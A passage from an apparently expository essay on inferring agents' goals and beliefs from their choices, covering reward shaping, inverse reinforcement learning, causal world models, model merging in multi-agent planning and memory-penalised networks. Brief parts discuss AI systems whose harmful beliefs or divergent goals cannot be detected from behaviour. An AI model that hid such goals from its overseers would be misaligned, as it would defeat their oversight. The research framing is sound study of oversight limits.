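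The original B, however, will pay only 0.3. It cares half as much about everything, including money, when it rains, so winnings that arrive in the rain are worth less to it. Economists use the term state-independent utility for the assumption that a gain or loss matters equally in every circumstance. An observer who assumes this about the original B will wrongly conclude that B gives rain a probability of 0.3, and no bet that B accepts or declines will reveal the mistake.

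### Rewards over many steps

More such trades are possible when an agent acts over many steps. Researchers usually describe the agent's goal by a reward function R(s, a, s′), the reward for taking action a in situation s and ending up in s′. The agent maximises its total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t for some discount factor γ below 1. Inferring the reward function from the agent's behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning.

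In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to change the reward without changing the best course of action. Assign any number Φ(s) to each situation, with 0 for situations that end the task, and let

new R(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is called potential shaping. Over a whole course of action, the added terms cancel in pairs, because each situation's Φ is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, leaving only −Φ of the starting situation. Every plan from the same start therefore changes in value by the same amount, so the plans' ranking stays the same.

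For example, two hikers can each go from a base to a hut and from the hut to a summit, where the walk ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, setting Φ to 10 at the hut and 0 elsewhere turns the first hiker's rewards into the second's.

| Step | First hiker | Second hiker |
|---|---|---|
| From base to hut | 0 | 9 |
| From hut to summit | 10 | 0 |
| Waiting at the hut | 0 | −1 |
| From hut back to base | 0 | −10 |

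The first hiker cares only about the summit. The second enjoys only reaching the hut, and climbs on because waiting or turning back would be unpleasant. From the base, climbing to the summit is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the first and 9 + 0 = 9 to the second. Going to the hut and turning back is worth 0 to both. The cancellation doesn't depend on where the paths lead, so rerouting them would not make the two hikers behave differently.

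In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which changes to a reward cannot be detected from different kinds of behaviour. Besides shaping, they describe moving reward between the possible results of one action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a path is equally likely to lead to a lake or a wood. A hiker who gets 4 from reaching the lake and nothing from the wood values the path at 2, as does a hiker who gets 2 from either. As long as the odds stay even, only the average affects whether they choose the path.

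If the path later leads to the lake three times in four, the first of these hikers values it at 3 and the second still at 2. An observer who knows only that the average was 2 can assign any reward x to the lake and 4 − x to the wood. The path's new value is then 1 + x/2, which could be any number. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version: a reward that fits all behaviour in one environment can give any value to an action in another environment where the action's possible results have different probabilities. The result requires rewards that depend on where an action leads, because rewards that depend only on the situation and the action can't be redistributed among the action's results.

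Agents that make mistakes reveal more about their rewards than agents that never do. Skalse and colleagues consider Boltzmann-rational agents, which choose better actions more often, following the same kind of rule as the two-option learner in an earlier section. If the amount of noise is known, such an agent's behaviour determines its reward up to shaping and redistribution, because how often it chooses an action shows how much worse that action is than the best one. A perfect agent's behaviour shows only which actions are best in each situation, so the others could be slightly worse or disastrous.

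Noise would also make A and B behave differently. Suppose each takes the umbrella with a probability given by the logistic function of the difference between its two expected costs. Before the cloud appears, the difference is 1 for both, so each takes the umbrella 73% of the time. After the cloud appears, A takes it 98.7% of the time and B 94.9%. Dividing by 1.9 or 2.8 did not change the order of the costs, but it changed the difference between them.

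### When the agent may be irrational

So far the observer has known how the agent turns its goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, a rule that takes any reward function and returns a way of behaving. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and blunders. They also assume that the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, so the observer can learn nothing more by watching it.

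Every reward function then fits every agent, because some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call their own proof trivial: take the planner that returns the observed behaviour whatever the reward. They single out some extreme pairs:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what it does and 0 for anything else, and it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
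- The agent loses 1 by doing exactly what it does, and it always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Simplicity gives little reason to reject these accounts, even though they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a pair. Given such a program for any pair that fits the behaviour, a few more instructions will run its planner on its reward to obtain the behaviour, and a few more will wrap that behaviour in a planner that ignores rewards. The result is the first extreme pair, which is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. The same argument covers the other two extreme pairs. Since complexity depends on the programming language, the argument assumes one that can express these operations briefly.

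In the previous section, the shortest rule for the walker's moves contained a goal square. That rule fits a walker that wants to reach the square and plans well, but it also fits one that wants nothing and goes there out of habit. All the short descriptions will mention the square in some form, but their length does not determine whether it belongs to the reward or to the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair for a human being is longer than the extreme ones, because a reasonable account of a person has to include how far each decision falls short of what the person wants. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of these people's preferences has to specify how much of each price was a mistake. Observers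 who know all the behaviour still disagree about such questions. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

A further result does not depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward and give the agent a planner that reverses the signs again before planning, its behaviour stays the same, and the description grows by little more than two minus signs. So even if the true pair of planner and rewards had the shortest description, a pair in which the agent wants the opposite of everything it really wants would be almost as short.

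This ambiguity doesn't affect prediction, since all the pairs yield the same forecasts, but it matters to someone who wants to help the agent get what it wants. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever the helper does, it loses at least half as much under some reward function as the worst possible policy could. Armstrong and Mindermann add that watching the agent in more environments does not necessarily help, although it would show how much the hiker likes the lake.

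Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply these. They infer that people share such assumptions from the fact that people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. That seems right, but people would agree just as much if the assumptions they shared were false.

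### Assumptions that narrow down the mind

An observer who knows an agent's utilities can infer its beliefs from its choices. In *Robust agents contain causal world models*, Richens and Everitt prove this for agents that choose well under many changes to their environment. The method, which Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety*, is to vary the circumstances gradually and note where the agent switches from one action to another. The two actions have equal expected utility at that point, so the observer can use the known utilities to solve for a probability. The theorem covers single decisions that do not alter the relevant parts of the environment.

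In the umbrella example, the starting belief that the method infers depends on the costs the observer assumes. Both agents switch when the evidence favours dry weather by 12 to 7. With A's costs, the two options are equally good when the probability of rain is 0.2, so the agent must have started at 0.3. With B's costs, they are equally good at about 0.47, so it must have started at 0.6. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both the goals and the model of the world from behaviour alone.

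Even an observer who knows an agent's goal cannot infer all of its beliefs from its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer cannot infer from an AI system's behaviour whether the system believes its decisions are harmful. Suppose half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. One doctor believes the drug makes no difference to anyone. Another believes it cures everyone who would otherwise have died and kills everyone else. Both expect half the patients to recover either way, so if they care only about the number of recoveries, they will make the same choices.

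Besides watching ordinary actions, observers can ask people to compare two stretches of experience and say which was better. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people make Boltzmann-type errors in these comparisons, enough comparisons determine the reward for every step that can occur. Comparisons without errors would show only which stretch is better, not by how much. When asked to compare walking from the base to the hut with doing nothing, the first hiker is indifferent and the second prefers the walk. Their answers are also behaviour, so a predictor that has to forecast such answers must distinguish the hikers.

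All these results concern agents whose behaviour follows a settled pattern. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) is about agents that are still learning what they like. An observer sees the learner's actions but not its rewards, and must infer how rewarding each option is.

One of the two kinds of learner is called no-regret because its average shortfall, compared with choosing the best option every time, shrinks to zero. Its choices reveal its favourite option but may reveal nothing else. Suppose a diner goes to the first of three restaurants every evening. The first might be worth 1 to the diner and the others nothing, or each might be worth a third. The diner has no shortfall in either case, and any method of guessing these values from the diner's choices will be wrong by a fixed amount per evening, on average, in at least one of the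 two cases.

The second kind of learner makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that gradually approach the true rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that counting this learner's choices is enough to recover the differences between rewards. Suppose the diner goes to the three restaurants on 60%, 30% and 10% of evenings. If the noise parameter β is 1, the first is worth ln(60/30), or about 0.69, more than the second, and the second is worth ln(30/10), or about 1.10, more than the third. Early choices based on poor estimates distort the counts, but their influence fades as the record grows, provided that no option becomes vanishingly rare.

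The counts do not determine the overall level of the rewards, so the observer has to fix their sum by convention. The differences between rewards also depend on β, and doubling β to 2 would halve them. In tasks with many situations, the method recovers only how the actions within each situation compare, so it cannot detect reward shaping.

Here an observer can infer the agent's preferences from its noise, and the agent's learning only delays this. Learning can also be informative, as with the two-option learner whose value for the unchosen option stayed the same, but in that case the predictor had access to the rewards and the learning rule.

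### Whether the difference is a fact

If no choice could distinguish A from B, one may doubt that they really differ. Economists have argued about a general form of this question since Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, objected to bringing psychology and brain science into their field. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, read Gul and Pesendorfer as claiming that only choices count as evidence for an economic theory and that a theory's content is only what it implies about choices. On this view, two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. "This agent gives rain a probability of 0.3 and hates getting wet" and "this agent gives rain a probability of 0.6 and dislikes getting wet half as much" would be two wordings of one claim, provided each also includes the right value for how much the agent dislikes carrying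 an umbrella.

Dietrich and List reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots to learn how people lived, so their theories are not only about pots. Similarly, economists can accept that choices are their only evidence and still treat them as evidence of something else, as the phrase "revealed preference" suggests. Dietrich and List also argue for treating mental states as real. Scientists normally accept the entities their best theories require, such as electrons, unless they have reason to doubt the theories. The best theories of economic decisions require preferences and beliefs, so economists should accept those too.

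This is a good reason to think that A has some beliefs and preferences, but a weaker reason to think that A gives rain a probability of 0.3 rather than 0.6, since a theory with either number fits all the choices. Dietrich and List accept that some differences that behaviour can't settle are meaningless. When an agent's choices between gambles are consistent, they determine its utilities only up to the zero point and the unit, as with temperature scales. Most economists consider it meaningless to ask whether one outcome has twice the utility of another.

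For other differences, Dietrich and List recommend looking for more evidence. They discuss the economist Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small one when offered only the medium and the small. No ranking of the apples fits both choices, but politeness explains them, and so does a more complicated set of preferences about apples in particular company. These explanations attribute different mental processes to the guest, and may also predict different answers if someone asks about the choice and different choices in new situations.

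Gul and Pesendorfer can reply that economists are free to choose their subject. *A Verdict on Mindless Economics*, a critical post on the blog Bet On It, grants them the sensible point that findings in one field cannot contradict a field that studies something else. The mathematics of prediction also partly supports them, because the minimal sufficient statistic for predicting choices omits everything they would omit. But choosing what to predict does not determine what exists. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that even standard economics has content that no procedure for eliciting choices can reveal.

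This dispute rests on a disagreement about what goals and beliefs are. If having a goal means being disposed to act in certain ways, a predictor that forecasts the agent perfectly in every relevant situation retains the goal by definition. A and B then have the same beliefs and desires under two descriptions. The best argument for this view is a challenge to its opponents to say how A and B differ. If B really finds rain more likely, we would expect it to say so or to look surprised by a dry day. Each of these reactions is a disposition, and once the predictor has to forecast them, A and B belong to different classes. If A and B share every conceivable reaction, it is hard to see what difference remains between them.

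If goals and beliefs are inner structures that cause behaviour, the class may omit them. Suppose A and B are programs that each store a probability of rain and a list of costs. An engineer sets the stored probability to 0.45 in both and changes nothing else. A's expected loss is now 4.5 without the umbrella and 2 with it, so A takes the umbrella. B's expected loss is 2.25 without it and about 2.38 with it, so B leaves the umbrella at home. The same internal change has different effects in the two programs, even though they respond alike to all evidence about the weather.

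Dietrich and List would probably want to side with the inner structures, but they identify mental states partly by the role these play for the agent. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* objects that hypotheses about such roles collapse into hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. If so, their position is closer to behaviourism than it appears. They could reply, as the engineer's test suggests, that a role can include how one inner state combines with others, which the agent's ordinary inputs and outputs need not reveal. A defender of dispositions could count the agent's response to the engineer as one more disposition, but including it would not improve predictions about agents that are never altered.

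A third program might store no probability of rain, only an instruction to leave the umbrella at home when the evidence favours dry weather by more than 12 to 7. It makes the same umbrella decisions as A and B, but the engineer has no stored probability to change. Whether we describe it as giving rain a probability of 0.3 or 0.6 is a matter of convention, like the choice of zero on the Celsius scale.

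## How the prediction task decides which mental differences matter

A predictor of umbrella decisions can ignore the difference between agents A and B unless it must also forecast how they would act after an engineer changed their stored probabilities. Similarly, the courier's depot was unnecessary for forecasting one door but became necessary when the forecast covered tomorrow's trips. A statistic is sufficient only relative to a target, and whoever builds the predictor chooses which actions, in which situations, the target includes.

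One rule holds for all such choices. Suppose a small target is part of a larger one, as the next action is part of the next hundred. The forecast for the larger target determines the forecast for the smaller one, so every statistic that is sufficient for the larger target is also sufficient for the smaller one. The minimal statistic for the smaller target is therefore a function of the minimal statistic for the larger. Removing questions from a target can merge classes but never split them, and adding questions can split classes but never merge them. For any goal or belief M,

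I(M;T for the smaller target) ≤ I(M;T for the larger target).

### Only the situations that occur

Earlier sections defined classes by comparing histories under every possible sequence of observations, including sequences that the agent's environment will never produce. Baltieri and colleagues also define models that cover only what can happen when a particular agent interacts with a particular environment. They call these models support-restricted, because the support of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero.

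The worked example is about predicting the environment, not the agent. It uses the controller with three memory modes from an earlier section. This controller either resets the environment's hidden state with a coin toss or leaves it unchanged. A model that predicts the environment under every sequence of actions needs infinitely many states, because someone could keep leaving the hidden state unchanged and collecting noisy evidence about it.

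The controller, however, never holds the state more than twice before resetting it again. That leaves only five situations to distinguish:

- The controller is about to reset, so nothing it has seen matters any longer.
- It is about to hold for the first time, having just seen a 0.
- It is about to hold for the first time, having just seen a 1.
- It is about to hold for the second time, having seen a 0 and then a 1.
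- It is about to hold for the second time, having seen two 1s.

A sixth state handles impossible questions, such as what the environment would show if the controller held the state three times in a row. The model returns a failure marker for these questions and stays in the sixth state from then on.

The same restriction can be applied to models of agents, with actions and observations swapped. A support-restricted model of an agent forecasts its actions for every sequence of observations that the environment can produce, and returns the failure marker for all others. Suppose the bookkeeper's colleague checks every payment instead of 99% of them. A loyal bookkeeper and a thief then act alike in every situation that can arise, so they share a class. If the record includes a theft from before the checks began, the predictor can discard that information. If the colleague missed one payment in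 a million, the theft would matter again, because the restriction removes only situations with zero probability. The information bottleneck, by contrast, can drop a situation because it is rare.

If the colleague later goes on holiday, the theft is still in the record but not in the predictor's statistic. Networks that learn from recorded behaviour can lose information in the same way, because their training data contain only situations that occurred. Baltieri and colleagues caution that a compact model learned from such records may describe one interaction rather than everything the environment could do. A compact model of an agent has the same limitation.

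With the failure marker, the prediction target also includes which situations can occur. In the controller's environment, both hidden states are equally likely after a reset followed by a 1 and then a 0, or by a 0 and then a 1. A model for all action sequences puts these two histories in one class, but the restricted model separates them because the controller resets after the first and holds after the second.

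Without the marker, the minimal statistic might not be unique. Consider a bookkeeper who would steal an unchecked payment, another who would not, and a third whose payments are always checked. The third acts like each of the others in every situation they share, but the first two act differently from each other. One could group the third with either of them and would have no reason to prefer one grouping. With the marker, the third bookkeeper has a class of her own, so this choice does not arise.

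Baltieri and colleagues prove that a forecast of the whole interaction, both observations and actions, determines the restricted classes. The probability of an action given an observation is the probability of both divided by the probability of the observation, provided the observation is possible. The number of restricted classes is therefore at most the number of classes for the joint process, plus one for the failure marker. The number of unrestricted classes has no such limit. In the example, the joint process has five classes, while the unrestricted environment has infinitely many.

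### A new environment

A predictor may also have to forecast what an agent will do in an environment where nobody has observed it. Bellot and colleagues work out how much an AI system's behaviour in one environment limits what it could do in another. They describe the system as if it used a causal model, which lists variables and gives a rule for how each depends on the others and on hidden factors. The AI takes the decision with the highest expected utility under this model. An observer sees the decisions, the circumstances and the results, including the utility, and the record includes every possible decision.

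Their main assumption, called grounding, is that the AI's model gives the right probabilities for the results of each decision in the observed environment. The model may still be wrong about the mechanisms that produce those results.

In the medical example from an earlier section, an AI chooses between two treatments and then encounters patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds at a set level. Of every 100 ordinary patients, 40 already have this blood pressure. The second drug changes nothing for them, so the AI's knowledge of how they respond still applies. The other 60 now have a blood pressure they never had in the record, and the AI's model could imply anything about them.

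| Recoveries per 100 patients | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 40 already at the set level | 20 | 40 |
| Among the other 60 | 0 to 60 | 0 to 60 |
| Total if everyone takes the second drug | 20 to 80 | 40 to 100 |

In the worst case for the second treatment, the AI expects 40 recoveries with the second treatment and 80 with the first, a difference of −0.4 as a share of all patients. In the worst case for the first treatment, it expects 20 recoveries with the first and 100 with the second, a difference of −0.8. Bellot and colleagues calculate these differences as lower bounds. Since each treatment could be the worse one, an observer can't rule out either.

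Their first theorem gives the general condition for ruling out a decision when an outside change fixes some variables. An observer can do so if and only if some other decision is better even in the least favourable case. If the condition fails, two causal models always exist that fit all the observed behaviour but differ on which decision is better. The theorem also covers decisions that depend on information about the individual patient.

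The answer therefore depends heavily on how familiar the new situation is. Suppose that 90 of every 100 ordinary patients had the set blood pressure, and that the first treatment cured 45 of them and the second all 90. Total cures per 100 patients would then be 45 to 55 for the first treatment and 90 to 100 for the second, so the observer could rule out the first. If fewer than half the patients ordinarily had the set blood pressure, no cure rates could rule out either treatment, because patients with unknown outcomes would outnumber those with known outcomes.

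Two AIs with different causal models may belong to the same class when the target covers only ordinary patients, but to different classes when it also includes patients on the second drug. The predictor can't tell from their behaviour with ordinary patients which model each AI has, so the larger target makes the forecast less certain without giving the predictor anything more to store. If the record also mentioned, for example, that one AI had learned from patients on the second drug, the predictor would need to store that clue, but only to forecast decisions about those patients.

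Bellot and colleagues also consider changes that are not specified exactly. If the AI knows only that blood pressure works differently at a new hospital, no record of its behaviour can rule out any decision. Some information about the change helps a little. Suppose the new patients are older, and 90% of them have the blood pressure that 40% had before. The lower bound is then −0.55 for the second treatment and −1, the lowest possible value, for the first. These bounds are not always tight, so the AI may be more predictable than they imply.

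The observer may also be unsure what the AI wants. Suppose the AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the official measure in at least 90% of the cases where that measure counts a patient as healthy. In the original example, the bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows of no connection between the two measures, both bounds are −1 and the AI's behaviour provides no information about what it will choose.

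### Many environments and many goals

Observing the AI in more environments narrows these bounds, and enough environments can reveal its causal model. Suppose a known share of patients takes the second drug, but the AI can't see which ones. The first treatment cures 40% of ordinary patients, and the second cures 60%. One AI believes the figures are 80% and 40% for patients on the second drug. If a third of patients take the drug, it expects the first treatment to cure (2/3) × 40% + (1/3) × 80%, or about 53%, and the second to cure (2/3) × 60% + (1/3) × 40%, also about 53%. It therefore switches from the second treatment to the first when the share passes one third.

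An observer who sees the switch can infer what the AI believes about the other patients, which no choice about ordinary patients could reveal. Among ordinary patients, who make up two thirds of the total, the second treatment is better by 20 percentage points. The AI must therefore believe that the second treatment is worse by 40 points among the remaining third, because that would exactly cancel the advantage.

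Another AI believes that, among patients on the second drug, the first treatment cures 20% and the second cures 80%. It never switches in this test, so the observer has to combine different changes. Suppose a third drug holds blood pressure at the other level, where this AI thinks the first treatment is better by 20 points. The AI then switches when half the patients take the third drug and the rest take neither, from which the observer can infer the 20-point difference. If every patient takes either the second or the third drug, the AI switches when a quarter take the second. Three times as many patients then take the third drug, so the second treatment's advantage among those on the second drug must be three times 20, or 60 points.

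*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that such tests can recover an agent's causal model of everything that affects its utility. The tests set a variable to a fixed value, transform it by a fixed rule, hide some of the agent's observations, or mix such changes at random. If the agent always chooses as well as possible, its choices determine which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities. If it falls slightly short, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may go undetected.

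The theorem has exceptions, but they require exact coincidences. Suppose one variable changes how widely another varies but not its average, and only the average affects the agent's utility. The agent's best choice then never depends on the first variable, so the agent's choices carry no information about that variable.

As in the umbrella example, the observer has to know the agent's utilities. In the first test, an AI that cared twice as much about patients on the second drug would also switch at one third if it believed the second treatment was only 20 points worse for them.

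Levine uses a thermostat to show why success across many changes requires knowledge of causes. If someone connects the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will make a cold room colder. To keep succeeding after such changes, an agent has to take into account what its actions now do. Levine adds that the theorem doesn't show whether or how the agent represents a causal model internally.

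A perfect predictor of such an agent can forecast its choices in every test, so anyone with the predictor can recover the causal model by using the forecasts in place of the agent's choices. The predictor therefore contains the agent's beliefs about everything that affects its utility, although not necessarily in the statistic it computes from the history. The theorem concerns agents that do well because their beliefs are close to the truth. If all the agents live in the same world and know it equally well, they share these beliefs. The predictor can then store the beliefs in its fixed rule, just as it can store a bookkeeper's goal there if the bookkeeper is always a thief.

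An agent can also reveal its knowledge by pursuing many goals in one environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider agents that are told to pursue a goal, such as reaching a certain situation or achieving several things in order. An agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible chance of success. If δ is 0.5, the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent.

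Richens and colleagues recover the agent's knowledge by giving it either-or goals. For example, someone might tell a robot either to wave and then have a sticky door open at most 60 times in 100 pushes, or to nod and then have it open more than 60 times. The robot can't control how often the door opens, so its choice of gesture shows which result is more likely. If someone repeats the instruction with other numbers in place of 60 and the robot switches from nodding to waving at about 70, the door must open about 70% of the time.

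Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a given result, and let n be the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle. The recovered probability then differs from P by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P and δ are both 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 for goals with 101 steps and 0.01 for goals with 10,001 steps. So even an agent that often fails reveals an accurate model of its environment if it can pursue long enough goals. For very unlikely results, though, the error can be large compared with P.

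Agents that are good only at producing an immediate result need not reveal any such model. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent put no limits on the probabilities, even if the agent always chooses the best action. An agent might prefer pushing a door to pulling it because pushing works 99% of the time and pulling 1%, or because pushing works 51% of the time and pulling 50%. A predictor that has to forecast only such choices can leave out the difference between these two cases.

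The original theorem also assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond both assumptions.

In these experiments the agent is given its goal, so the goal is part of the record. Richens and colleagues contrast their method with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goal from its behaviour and a model of its world. Each method needs either the goal or the world model to infer the other. A wide range of tasks can therefore force a predictor to keep information about what an agent knows, but that range alone does not separate what the agent believes from what it wants.

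### The predictor's own decisions

So far, any difference in the agent's behaviour has mattered. Someone who predicts others in order to decide what to do can also ignore differences in behaviour that don't affect their decision.

Planners that predict other agents often use the framework in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005). The planner assigns probabilities to states of the world and to different models of the other agent. Some models attribute beliefs, preferences and rational choice to the other agent, whose beliefs may include beliefs about the planner. Other models are simple rules, such as choosing each action with a fixed frequency. If a model with beliefs and a simple rule predict the same behaviour, the planner can treat them as one.

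In *Minimal Mental Models* (2007), Pynadath and Marsella asked how many models a planner needs. They simulated a school bully who decides whether to pick on a victim while another student looks on and may laugh. The bully wants power for himself, approval from the onlooker and less power for the victim, and each type of bully weights these wishes differently. A teacher may do nothing, or she may scold or punish the bully, the onlooker or the whole class.

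The bully has to predict the teacher, who cares about the power of all three students. How she weights each student determines when she will punish someone. If the three weights add up to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, there are 66 possible teachers. Each teacher has seven possible responses to each of the four combinations of actions by the bully and the onlooker, which makes 7⁴, or 2,401, possible policies. To find a teacher's policy, the bully works out how he and the onlooker would respond to each possible policy and picks the one that best serves the teacher's weights.

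Pynadath and Marsella give three algorithms for shortening the list of teachers. All three take one candidate at a time and compare it with the models already kept.

- Behaviour equivalence discards the candidate if a teacher already on the list has the same policy.
- Utility equivalence calculates how well the bully does if he prepares for the candidate and meets her, and how well he does if he prepares for a teacher on the list but meets the candidate. It discards the candidate if the mistake costs him nothing.
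- Approximate utility equivalence also discards the candidate if the mistake costs him no more than a chosen amount.

They ran the algorithms for 66 types of bully, whose weights also changed in steps of 0.1.

| Types of bully | Models left after merging equal behaviour | Models left after merging equal utility |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 5 | 4 |
| 11 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 |

Across all 4,356 pairs of bully and teacher, the teachers used only eight of the 2,401 policies. This is largely because every type of bully would rather avoid punishment, so it makes no sense for a teacher to punish him when he behaves and ignore him when he doesn't. Most differences in how much the teacher cares about each student therefore never affect what she does.

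Utility equivalence also removes differences that don't affect what the bully wants. A bully who cares only about hurting the victim can ignore whether the teacher will punish him. He still needs to know whether she will punish the onlooker, because that could affect whether the onlooker laughs, and the laughter hurts the victim too. But if the onlooker will laugh whatever the teacher does, the bully can ignore that as well. Two bullies may therefore need different statistics for the same teacher.

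In the simulated classroom, seven types of bully can use a single model for all teachers if they accept a 10% loss of expected utility. Fourteen other types need more than one model even if they accept a 100% loss, because acting on the wrong model can make their expected utility negative. Pynadath and Marsella point out that the exact numbers are specific to this simulation.

Merging by utility is also riskier than merging by behaviour when the bully is unsure which teacher he has. Suppose picking on the victim gains him 1 if the teacher merely scolds him and 10 if she ignores him. It is his best choice with either teacher, so he loses nothing by confusing them, and utility equivalence merges them. Now suppose he thinks there is an even chance that his teacher is strict, in which case he would lose 5. If the alternative is the scolding teacher, picking on the victim has an expected value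 of −2, so he should leave the victim alone. If the alternative is the teacher who ignores him, the expected value is 2.5, so he should pick on the victim. His best choice now depends on the difference between the two merged teachers. The algorithm merges them anyway because it tests each mistake as if the bully were certain about the teacher.

Merging by behaviour avoids the problem because it never changes the planner's best plan. Zeng and Doshi call the remaining models a behaviourally minimal set. In one of their tests, a drone pursued a fugitive who was looking for a safe house but didn't know his own location. Thirty models of the fugitive, with different initial beliefs about where he was, fell into 16 groups.

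Merging equivalent models made planning much faster. In the game with the tiger and the pot of gold, it reduced the time to plan four steps from 5.8 seconds to 0.47. Planning eight steps took 10.5 seconds with merging and ran out of memory without it. The number of groups also fell as the end of the plan approached. When few steps remain, there are fewer future actions to predict, so more beliefs lead to the same behaviour. At the last step, players who always choose a definite action can differ only in whether they listen, open the left door or open the right door.

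In *A Value Equivalence Approach for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, Conroy, Zeng and colleagues (2016) went further and merged models that give the planner the same expected value. In one of their simulations, a defending drone has to intercept another drone before it raids a base. The raider can take different routes that call for the same interception, so the defender gains nothing by telling them apart. With this method they could plan up to ten steps ahead, but with the method based on behaviour they could not plan seven. In battles from the computer game StarCraft, their method reduced the number of models by a further 20 to 30%.

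However, two models with equal value can call for different responses. Suppose a raider will come by either the left road or the right road, and a guard can block only one. A guard who knows which road the raider will take does equally well in either case, but has to block a different road in each. If these are the only two models of the raider, Conroy and colleagues' definition would merge them, and the guard would block the wrong road for one of them. Pynadath and Marsella's test would keep both, because it calculates the result of preparing for one and meeting the other. Conroy and colleagues' guarantee limits the change in the value the planner expects, which may differ from the value it gets.

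Pynadath and Marsella make an exception for planners who care about another agent's mental state for its own sake. A teacher may prefer that her students like her rather than fear her, even if they obey her completely either way. Members of a team may value agreement about the plan even when they could do their jobs without it. Merging by behaviour would then remove a difference that matters to the planner, although utility equivalence can keep it if the planner's utility includes the mental state.

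For this teacher, the students' feelings M are part of the target, so a sufficient statistic T must satisfy I(M;H|T) = 0, meaning that it keeps all the information the history H contains about those feelings. She can no longer discard a smile or a frightened look just because it doesn't help predict whether they will obey. But if fear and affection leave exactly the same traces in the record, she can't tell which one her students feel, even from the full history. She would need other evidence, such as the brain signals that some researchers record alongside choices and train their networks to predict as well.

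## Experiments with information-limited networks fitted to choices

Researchers can find out what a predictor keeps in practice by training a neural network to forecast an agent's choices, penalising it for storing information, and examining what remains in its memory. If the agent is a program they wrote, they can compare that memory with the program's variables. *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs* (Miller, Eckstein and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method and tried it first on artificial agents, then on rats.

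### A penalty on memory

A recurrent neural network reads a record one step at a time, updating a list of numbers and using them to predict the next event. The list is therefore the network's statistic. Miller and colleagues allowed their network five such numbers, called latent variables, or latents. A separate small network updates each latent, whereas an ordinary recurrent network updates all its numbers together.

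Before the next step, each latent passes through a noisy channel, which multiplies its value by a number m and adds random noise of size σ. Training sets both m and σ. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distribution of the channel's output, given the latent's value, and a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If m is 0 and σ is 1, the two distributions are the same whatever the latent's value, so the penalty is zero and no information gets through. Miller and colleagues call such a channel closed. An open channel typically has m near 1 and little noise, and its penalty rises with how precisely it transmits the latent's value.

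On average, the penalty is at least as large as the mutual information between the channel's input and output. The two are equal if the outputs as a whole follow a standard normal distribution. In that case, the average penalty is one bit per step for noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and about 3.3 bits for noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

Training minimises the prediction error plus β times the sum of all the penalties, so a larger β here leaves the network with less memory. The inputs to each latent's update also pass through penalised channels, so a latent that changes with both the last choice and the last reward incurs a penalty for each. Training therefore favours simple update rules as well as a small statistic.

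### Artificial agents

The first artificial agent was the two-option Q-learner from an earlier section, in the version that leaves the value of the unchosen option unchanged. It produced 1,000 sessions of 500 choices each, while the chance of a reward on each side drifted. After training, two of the network's five latents had open channels, and the other three stayed near zero. The two open latents closely followed Q-left and Q-right, except that they were centred on 0 instead of 0.5. Each changed only when the learner chose the corresponding option.

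A perfect predictor of this learner needs both values, but it could store them in another form, such as their sum S and their difference D. The latents probably matched the values one to one because of the penalty on inputs. After a left choice with reward r,

new D = 0.85 × D − 0.15 × S + 0.3 × r,

new S = 0.85 × S − 0.15 × D + 0.3 × r.

Updating D requires S, the choice and the reward, and updating S requires D, the choice and the reward, which makes six open inputs in total. Q-left and Q-right each require only the choice and the reward, which makes four. Both pairs of numbers give the same forecasts, but Q-left and Q-right, the agent's own variables, incur a smaller penalty on inputs. The penalty would not favour the agent's own variables if their updates needed more inputs than those of another set of numbers that gave the same forecasts.

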